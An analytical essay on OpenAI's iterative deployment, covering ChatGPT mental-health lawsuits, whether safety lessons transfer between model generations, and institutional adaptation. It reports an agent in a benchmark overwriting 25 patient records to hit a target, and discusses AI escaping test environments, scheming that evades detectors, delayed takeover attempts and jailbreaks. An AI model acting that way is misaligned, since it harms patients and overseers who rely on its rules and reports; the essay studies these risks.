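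On 26 August 2025, the family of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. The family alleged that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including access to emergency services. In its formal defence in November, the company argued that the teenager's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused what happened (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

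That month, lawyers for other plaintiffs asked a court to handle eight such cases together. Their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependence. They allege that ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, affirmed whatever users felt, kept conversations going and was available at any hour. Customers also like most of these features.

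OpenAI had started making changes by then. In September it was testing a system that could route individual messages in sensitive conversations to a better-suited model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). On 3 October it updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards help. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating ChatGPT's.

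On 27 October, OpenAI published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble. The second row of the table applies those estimates to the 700 million weekly users that the plaintiffs' petition gives for August 2025.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
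|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people, at 700 million users | 490,000 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| Fall in undesired replies in everyday use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired replies on a hard test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
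| Desired replies on the same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any large population includes many people in distress, and some of them will have found the chatbot helpful. The three groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

OpenAI acknowledged that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 users, it will flag about 6 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a small change in how often it wrongly flags people would change the estimate a great deal.

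The improvements are probably real, since clinicians' ratings, automated tests and everyday use all showed them, but their size is less certain. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to fail, so the August version's score of 27% doesn't mean it handled most troubled users badly. All of these figures measure what the model wrote, and OpenAI gave none for how the people in those conversations fared afterwards.

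A lower failure rate can also leave many failures if the audience keeps growing. A 65% cut leaves 35 undesired replies for every 100 there were before. If the audience then grows from 700 million to 1.2 billion and the share of people in distress stays the same, the 35 become 60, so the total falls by only 40%.

This work is OpenAI's best evidence for the value of learning from a large public. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the one-in-10,000 rate used in the calculation above. A company that sampled 5,000 ordinary messages would probably have missed them. OpenAI therefore needed public use to discover the problem and measure its extent, but it could then check each new model on about a thousand difficult conversations without exposing anyone.

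Critics can reply that OpenAI didn't need public release even to discover the danger. Any of the 170 clinicians could have told it years earlier that lonely or delusional people would confide in a machine that always answers. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance when it released the April update, but their work was not yet part of its release process. This weakens the claim that only release could have revealed the danger, but doesn't refute it, because a psychiatrist's warning would not have told OpenAI whether to expect a thousand such users or a million.

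### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve of the California cases, including the one from August 2025, and paused them until another judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and the teenager's father had opposed it. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

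By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, whereas people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. OpenAI says it provides a service, while the families say it designed a product to favour emotional intimacy over safety. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge in a separate federal case, over a murder and suicide, refused to wait for the related case in state court.

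State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to make them dependent. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to AP's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

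Some of the newer suits concern harm after the October 2025 update. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that over three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The family also alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If these allegations are accurate, the new safeguards failed in a case with explicit warning signs as well as subtle ones, though one death can't show whether the update reduced deaths overall.

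Lawsuits might discourage a company from admitting mistakes, since anything it publishes may be used in court. So far the effect on OpenAI looks mixed. It blamed a user's misuse in its legal defence but published its figures on distress two months after the first of the grouped suits. The timing of its August post suggests that legal pressure can also speed up disclosure.

### Days for one failure, months for the other

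OpenAI's method requires it to notice a failure, diagnose it, correct it and prevent it from recurring. The flattering update began on 24 April 2025. The harm to users in distress has no clear starting date, so the table's count starts on 2 May 2025, when OpenAI publicly acknowledged that sycophancy could affect mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-4o had been in use for a year by then.

| Step | Flattering update | Users in distress |
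|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 days | Unknown, but OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance by 2 May |
| Diagnose | 8 days, to the detailed explanation | Nearly 6 months, to the first estimates of its extent; the courts have still to settle what caused the harm |
| Correct | 5 days, to the end of the rollback | 5 months, to the October update, which reduced the failures but did not end them |
| Prevent recurrence | New launch rules after 8 days | Nearly 6 months, to the addition of new standard tests for later models |

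Prevention was the weakest step. In May, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even without perfect measurements. In August it launched GPT-5 while still working on better tests for distress, as it acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models until October. The August version scored poorly on the new mental health test, which suggests that running it before the launch would have given OpenAI good reason to delay.

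The April failure was easier to handle than dependence or delusion because it was sudden. Users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, and OpenAI knew which change to undo. Dependence or delusion may develop over months, while each reply looks harmless and the user feels understood. No earlier version is known to be safe, and the people in most danger may be the least able to recognise the danger. Relatives often see the conversations only afterwards, which is partly why so much of the evidence came through journalists and lawyers.

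Whether OpenAI learns of a failure depends on who reads the complaints as well as on whether anyone makes them, and even a direct warning may be missed. Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

Fixing the model was much easier than recovery has been for some users. Two of the plaintiffs who sued in October 2026 are recovering from what their lawyers describe as psychosis caused by ChatGPT, and the families of those who died can get only compensation.

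OpenAI could look for harm that develops slowly by following volunteers for several months before a full release and asking how their lives were going, not just whether they liked the last reply. But it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. A three-month study of any of those versions would have ended after OpenAI had replaced that version.

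## Whether lessons from one system hold for the next

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models so often that most of what it learned from one version was useful only if it applied to another. TRANSFER is the assumption that lessons from one system still hold for the next. The assumption matters more as AI approaches AGI, because a developer has to learn how to handle a dangerous system from safer ones.

In March 2025, OpenAI defended the assumption that lessons from one system hold for the next in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which said the company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly but now expected a series of steps. OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrived suddenly, experience with weaker systems would teach developers little about it, and they could only rehearse by treating those systems as if they were dangerous. With gradual progress, developers can learn from each system how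 to make the next one safe, so OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI warned against assuming that current training methods produce aligned models by default, and wrote that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. By its own account, it was then moving to a new paradigm of models that reason step by step before they answer, so it was relying on lessons from earlier systems to carry over while changing the kind of system it had to learn about.

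### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of discontinuous thinking was its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2. The company wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. In an earlier wording, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and helped write its announcement. He accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He said none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

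The 2019 announcement supports him. In it, OpenAI said that it was withholding the model because it feared malicious use, and that the field would eventually have to decide what to publish. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and did not mention AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI's later account is partly true, because its staff did see the release partly as practice for AGI, but people who expect steady progress have just as much reason to practise.

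In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman agreed with Brundage that iterative deployment came out of the GPT-2 release, but called the worry misplaced.

### Whether unneeded caution was a mistake

Brundage accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but he objected that nobody knew this beforehand (quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). He feared OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone worried about a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping".

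Hindsight is a poor way to judge whether a delay was justified, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm if its developer releases it at once, and a delay would prevent that harm but do 2 units of harm itself. Immediate release would do 5 units of harm on average, so the developer should wait. Yet 19 times out of 20, the delay will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the developer faced the same choice with 20 unrelated models, there would be a 36% chance that none of them would have caused the harm. The developer would then seem overcautious, even though it had made the right decision each time.

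But perhaps the real chance was never as high as 5%, and a long run of false alarms is one of the few ways to find that out. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, came to think that people who worry about AI do exaggerate in this way. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he wrote that well-founded forecasts of harm do eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting the harm's timing, scale and severity. A longer extract, in *GPT2, Five Years On*, shows that he had grown wary of licences for AI developers and other policies based on a confident view of the risk, partly because governments rarely give powers back. His warning applies much less to the GPT-2 delay, which lasted nine months and gave no government any power.

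According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, people in AI policy mostly welcomed the delay in releasing GPT-2 as a first step toward rules for publishing risky research, whether or not GPT-2 itself was risky.

People who fear superintelligence say that developers will have to get it right on the first try. In *AI #106*, Mowshowitz pointed out the irony that their critics now expect the warnings to be right on the first try too. If one mistaken early warning discredits all later ones, developers can respond only to harm that is already visible, which will be too late when the technology is improving rapidly.

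OpenAI's current principles are closer to Brundage's view than its account of GPT-2 is. In the same April 2026 text, Altman wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its restrictions as evidence came in. The company did this with GPT-2 in 2019, so by that standard the worry about the model was reasonable, even though the danger never came.

### Three kinds of continuity

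Even if AI becomes more useful in small steps, its failures may not change in small steps. "Continuous" can describe changes in a model's measured ability, the types of failure it is prone to, or the harm an error causes, and these can change at different rates.

| What may change gradually | What a developer could then predict | How it might jump |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ability, such as test scores or the length of tasks a model can finish | Roughly how capable the next system will be | A new training method adds an ability all at once |
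| Types of failure | Which faults to test for and which remedies to try | A model starts to manage something that earlier ones always failed at, such as escaping from a test environment |
| The cost of an error | How much it can safely leave to fix after release | A customer connects the same model to a bank's payment system |

Suppose an escape takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will escape in about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it will escape in 12% of them, at 95% in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A researcher who counted only escapes would see almost none and then, perhaps two or three models later, a great many, even though the success rate on single steps had improved steadily.

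The harm an error can do depends partly on what people let a model do. Developers and customers could therefore keep that harm growing slowly, however fast models improve, by expanding an agent's permissions gradually, but competition gives them a reason to expand permissions faster.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next.

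Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he thinks several of OpenAI's systems, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and its first reasoning model, o1, may already have been jumps. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when safety methods stop working and failures become far more dangerous. He thinks these two changes will probably happen together, because a model that can get around its safeguards can also do more harm once it does.

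This would also weaken OpenAI's practice of stacking several defences, which it borrowed from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. Suppose it has five layers, from safety training to monitoring after release, and each misses one dangerous failure in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one failure in 100,000 gets past all of them. If the skill that defeats one layer also defeats the others, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz would count the four layers after training as at most one extra chance to catch a failure, so at best one in 100 would get through. He accepts that the layers help more against misuse and against strange malfunctions in which nothing is trying to get past them.

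### The first critical attempt

The strictest argument against lessons carrying over from one system to the next concerns the first system able to defeat human oversight. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from June 2022, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares develop the point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by dividing AI development into Before, when a misaligned system could not kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could. In the After period, developers have to rely on methods they could test only in the Before period.

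Their companion text, quoted in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains why the two periods differ. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance. They compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town, where he knows the townspeople can still throw him out. Yudkowsky argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, because developers still have to apply their lessons to a situation in which "failure kills the observer".

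Yudkowsky (2026) illustrates the argument with space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Controllers lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had plenty of experience with earlier spacecraft, but nobody could reach the valve by the time this fault mattered.

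Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that experiments with weaker AI teach nothing. Paul Christiano accused him of switching between that claim and the more modest claim that developers have to succeed on the first critical try. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one of his defenders answered that the question is whether people will learn *enough* beforehand. Another commenter concluded that the two camps disagree about how much carries over, and that Yudkowsky's historical analogies can't settle it. That seems right. The Mars Observer shows that experienced engineers can fail on a new attempt, but other probes have reached Mars.

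A third commenter defined a one-shot problem as one where the attempt is both unlike all earlier attempts put together and likely to kill everyone if it fails. An AI that can defeat oversight clearly meets the second condition, but it is an open question whether it would also fail in ways that nobody has seen before. A review of the book in Lawfare likewise found its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system.

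### Weaker forms of the same faults

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI and wrote the "non-review", defended the claim that lessons carry over from one system to the next more fully in its comments than OpenAI had in its March 2025 document. He argues that developers give each generation of AI longer tasks and more authority than the last, so they can apply what they learn from earlier problems to the next one. He therefore doesn't expect a single decisive test, because developers never have to go straight from a chatbot that gives out drug recipes to an AI that could take over the world.

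In Barak's version of the story there are many Bobs. The first is an intern, later ones manage teams, and eventually one is the real mayor of a town and another governs a province. Disaster could come without warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects to see failures "growing in magnitude" along the way. In the 20-step example, for instance, when the agent can escape in only 1% of its attempts, it leaves 99 failed attempts for every success, and anyone who reads its logs can find them.

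Barak conceded that people might explain the warnings away, in which case humanity would have had many chances and missed them all. He also conceded that if AI systems deeply integrated into the economy all turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to extinction.

The best objection to his argument concerns how developers respond to the warnings. Suppose researchers catch a model scheming and train it until they no longer catch it. They may have removed the scheming, or only the part they could detect, and their test gives the same result either way. Another commenter warned that falling failure rates will look like progress in both cases. The real test of the detector comes only when an AI could succeed at scheming, and nobody can repeat that test after improving the detector.

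An AI might also see that an early takeover attempt would fail, and wait. Barak replied that such a model would have to care only about takeover and be content to let a later model carry it out. That reply is good if models acquire many small, clumsy misaligned habits, as they have so far, but weaker if a model with entirely different goals can work out that being caught would end its chance of achieving them.

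Barak's case is strongest for faults such as flattery, false reports and tampering with tests, which appear in minor forms long before they can do serious damage. It is weakest for concealment, because researchers can study only the attempts that failed. Methods for reading a model's internal workings might help by exposing a bad intention before the model acts on it. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that researchers would still be relying on an untested theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes superintelligent.

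### What changes between generations

Researchers can check whether good behaviour persists from one ordinary model to its successor, though nobody can yet run this experiment on a superintelligence. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put agents in 40 simulated workplaces where they could meet a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result just above the limit. One model treated these as probable data entry errors and overwrote all 25 records.

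The 12 current models broke the rules in 0% to 62.8% of their runs, and most did so in at least a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 21.2%. Li and colleagues also compared current models with their predecessors in nine product families. The rate of rule-breaking had fallen in five families and risen in four, about what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model with no violations, which shows that an agent can be capable without breaking the rules. AI judges graded the runs, and the researchers say the results don't show how often such violations happen in real workplaces or how any training method affects them.

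*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from tests of two generations of four model families, using prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The prompts' success rate fell for two families and rose for the other two, including OpenAI's. For the GPT models, it fell by 4% with text-only prompts but rose by 18% when the prompts included images, so on this test the safety gain with text did not carry over to images.

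A third study suggests how a developer could miss such changes. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The third generation was easier to attack than the second, and the fourth was the safest, though the researchers ran the search only three times per model. Attacks that worked on the earlier generations succeeded against the fourth less than 3% of the time, while a new search aimed at the fourth succeeded about 12% of the time. A developer that only repeated its old tests would have thought the new model was at least four times as safe as it was.

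All three studies count against the idea that models automatically become safer as they improve. They are weaker evidence about developers' methods, because they don't show what each company had learned from its older model or whether it applied what it learned. A developer can reuse a method on a new model even when the old model's safety results no longer hold. OpenAI used much the same training from human feedback for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but it had to check each new model again, and in July 2026 its existing tests missed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks.

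Altman wrote in April 2026 that the emergent behaviours of AI would become increasingly difficult to foresee. OpenAI could measure how well its lessons carry over by using each model to forecast which failures the next one will have and how often, and publishing those forecasts before testing begins. If the forecasts got worse from one generation to the next, that would be a warning that the lessons were failing to carry over. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can be great only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop, and OpenAI could base that decision on the record of its forecasts.

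## How far institutions have adapted

Even if a developer's lessons stopped applying to new models, gradual release could still make the world safer by giving everyone else time to prepare. This depends on UPTAKE, the assumption that institutions use that time. California and the European Union have laws that bind the makers of advanced AI. Both sets of laws took effect roughly three years after ChatGPT came out. By October 2026, Congress had passed no comparable law on safety or for workers. The earliest preparations were in cyber defence, where people acted on forecasts before the public had anything to try.

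### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it. The same distinction exists in climate policy, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

They trace harm through five steps, using the example of spear phishing, or fraudulent email written for a particular victim. A company builds a general-purpose model (development), which becomes available to the public (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write to employees of an arms manufacturer (use). One of them is deceived by the email, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files (initial harm). The criminal sells a weapon's designs to a foreign state, which copies the weapon and kills people with it (impact).

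Staged release, filters and account bans all act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

| Type of measure | What it reduces | In the spear-phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Companies make their employees' names and contact details harder to find |
| Defence | The initial harm from that use | Staff learn to spot fraudulent email, and very few people can open sensitive files |
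| Remedy | The impact of that harm | The company keeps false documents on its servers, so the buyer can't trust the stolen ones |

Modest measures at several steps have a large combined effect. If criminals send 1,000 of these emails, 2% of them succeed, and a tenth of the break-ins end in serious damage, the result is two disasters. Halving each of the three numbers reduces the average to 0.25.

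Adaptation matters more as capabilities spread, because a company's safeguards cover only its own models. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues report that 29 organisations had trained 56 models by 2024, each with more computing power than was used for GPT-3.

Bernardi and colleagues differ from OpenAI over what makes people adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that more use of AI would generally lead to good, and that wider access would bring better research and more people contributing ideas. On this view, release itself causes much of the adaptation, because people encounter the technology and adjust. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some adaptation is spontaneous but think it usually takes deliberate effort. British pedestrians became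 more careful around cars, but governments also set speed limits and ran safety campaigns. The response to smoking took decades, even after people widely understood the harm.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. Public release helps mostly with identifying risks. The paper recommends staged release for that reason and because it gives society more time to adapt, but a government that has seen what a model can do still has to hire and fund inspectors.

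### From release to resilience

OpenAI has moved towards the planners' view. In November 2025 it described two schools of thought about AI. One treats AI as a "normal technology" like the printing press, which spreads slowly enough for people to adapt and for ordinary policy to work. OpenAI thought this roughly fitted the models of the day. It wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on nearly all uses of them, and no patchwork of 50 state laws. The other school expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than any technology before it. In that case, OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much, and thought companies would have to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

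OpenAI said that accountability to public institutions mattered most whether AI progressed slowly or quickly. But its scheme leaves legislatures with little to do, since new laws are mostly unnecessary if progress is slow and mostly useless if it is fast. A legislature can't tell how fast progress will be until late, and if it is fast, the only laws available will be those passed while it still seemed slow. OpenAI was also admitting that ordinary lawmaking might not adapt in time in the scenario its safety plan exists to handle.

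Under either school, OpenAI wanted a resilience ecosystem modelled on cybersecurity. Altman explained why at an April 2026 event, recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). He said "classical" thinking about AI safety had assumed there would be very few AI systems, so the world would be fine if their makers aligned them. He now expected many systems, including open models that nobody can withdraw, and wanted an "emergent response across society". Known defenders would get new models first and use them to fix software. The world would also need detection systems and rapid treatments for engineered diseases, he said, because someone would eventually use a model to make a pathogen.

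At the same event, Altman recalled walking through San Francisco in a mask one night in early 2020, past crowded restaurants, because OpenAI's staff had been watching the COVID figures and expected a shutdown. He said the present felt similar, with models already at a new level that society had yet to absorb. The story supports Bernardi and colleagues more than it supports the case for gradual release, since the figures were public and the people who prepared early did so because they believed a forecast.

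The same day, OpenAI published 20 proposals for what it called industrial policy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, half of the plan concerns the economy. It includes a public wealth fund, benefits that follow workers between employers, and cash or wage insurance that expands automatically once disruption passes a set threshold. The other half concerns resilience. It includes coordinated plans for containing a dangerous model and a system for reporting failures and near misses, which an OpenAI researcher at the event compared to the one in aviation. Some of the proposals, such as audits of the most capable models, apply to AI development and so are not strictly adaptation.

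Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe." His main example is electricity. Edison's power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, and fires and electrocutions followed until testing laboratories and wiring codes made electricity safe. The first National Electrical Code came in 1897. Zaremba says people had decades to adapt to electricity but will have years to adapt to AI.

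The Foundation has begun to fund some of this. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest a total of at least $1 billion over the next year in medicine, jobs, communities and resilience. A few months later, Zaremba reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. According to 凤凰网, by December it had approved $1 billion in grants of all kinds within eight months and paid out several hundred million, so it seems to be on schedule.

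The Foundation is starting from a small base. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave away about $41 million in 2025 and ended that year with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. The $130 million for resilience is less than a tenth of 1% of that holding. The Foundation can't spend shares in a private company like cash, but its wealth comes from the company's high value, which depends on the same speed that makes resilience urgent.

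### Laws in Europe and America

The European Union began work on AI law before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and member states were drafting rules for general-purpose models during 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These include documenting the models and assessing the most serious risks of the most powerful ones. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire.

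California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training began and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, including loss of control of a model.

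US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 9 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. A week later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

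On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee at each company read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On the day he signed it, Trump also promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

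An outside auditor would be a real improvement if it could publish unfavorable findings. But a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary agreement, and those with the most reason to want an audit, such as a firm whose servers an AI agent has entered, have no right to demand one.

### Jobs

Losing jobs is people's greatest worry about AI, according to polling by the American think tank Searchlight, reported in its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. Evidence that AI is causing such losses has been less clear. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Yale's Budget Lab examined the whole American job market that autumn and found no clear disruption.

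Both can be right. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about a quarter of 1%, which is easy to miss in national figures. A government that waits for those figures will respond late, even if graduates have known for two years that something is wrong.

Policy has barely moved beyond proposals. Searchlight and the Niskanen Center, another think tank, want Congress to expand existing unemployment and retraining programmes for everyone, since few people can prove that AI took their job. OpenAI's automatic safety net would also avoid the need for such proof, and Congress could pass it now but pay for it only if the disruption came. But Congress would first have to agree on a threshold, and the research that might inform one is at an early stage. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 policy projects from more than 400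 responses and gave them $1 million in total, an average of about $71,000 each, plus credits for using its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that one group will design a "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, and another will link signs of disruption to prepared responses. The groups will report in 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

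### Cyber defence

Some defenders did act early. Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA, the American military's research agency, which funded work on protecting infrastructure because it expected AI that finds security holes to become widespread. DARPA announced a contest for AI systems that find and repair such holes in August 2023, when public models were still poor at this. Anthropic's partners, who got Mythos in April 2026, also had a head start.

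OpenAI made its largest contribution later. On 3 September 2026 it pledged $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help for cyber defence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI is giving priority to operators of essential services in the United States. Brockman has described a "defenders window", the limited period in which defenders have strong models and most attackers don't. Lehane expects open models to get closer and closer to the current frontier.

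We can't tell from a pledge made in September whether defenders used the models in time. That depends on how many security holes they closed, and which ones, before attackers had comparable tools. Altman's example in April was a power plant running software that nobody there has understood for 20 years. Suppose its operator needs nine months to replace that software, and openly available models are six months behind the best ones. Even if the operator starts on the first day, attackers will have comparable tools three months before the work is finished. A bank with a large security staff might need only a week. Zaremba therefore wants to concentrate the Foundation's money on organisations that can't afford to defend themselves. AI has sped up finding holes more than any other part of the work, but the power plant's difficulty is with everything that comes afterwards.

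### How long it took

| Area | What became public | What institutions did | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Senate hearing on rules for AI, May 2023 | 6 months |
| Law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for makers of general-purpose models, August 2025 | 32 months |
| Law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | California's SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 34 months |
| Law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Voluntary White House accord, September 2026 | 46 months |
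| Law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Federal law on AI safety | None by October 2026 |
| Work | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Federal programme for workers displaced by AI | None by October 2026 |
| Cyber defence | Anthropic's account of Mythos, April 2026 | OpenAI's $1 billion pledge, September 2026 | 5 months |
| Cyber defence | No strong public model yet | DARPA's contest, August 2023 | Acted beforehand |

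ChatGPT's release is the fair starting point for measuring how long California took to pass SB 53, because gradual release was meant to give people an early look. OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 before Newsom signed the law, so California was regulating systems several steps beyond the one that had first caught its attention. Counted from the September 2024 release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the law took only a year.

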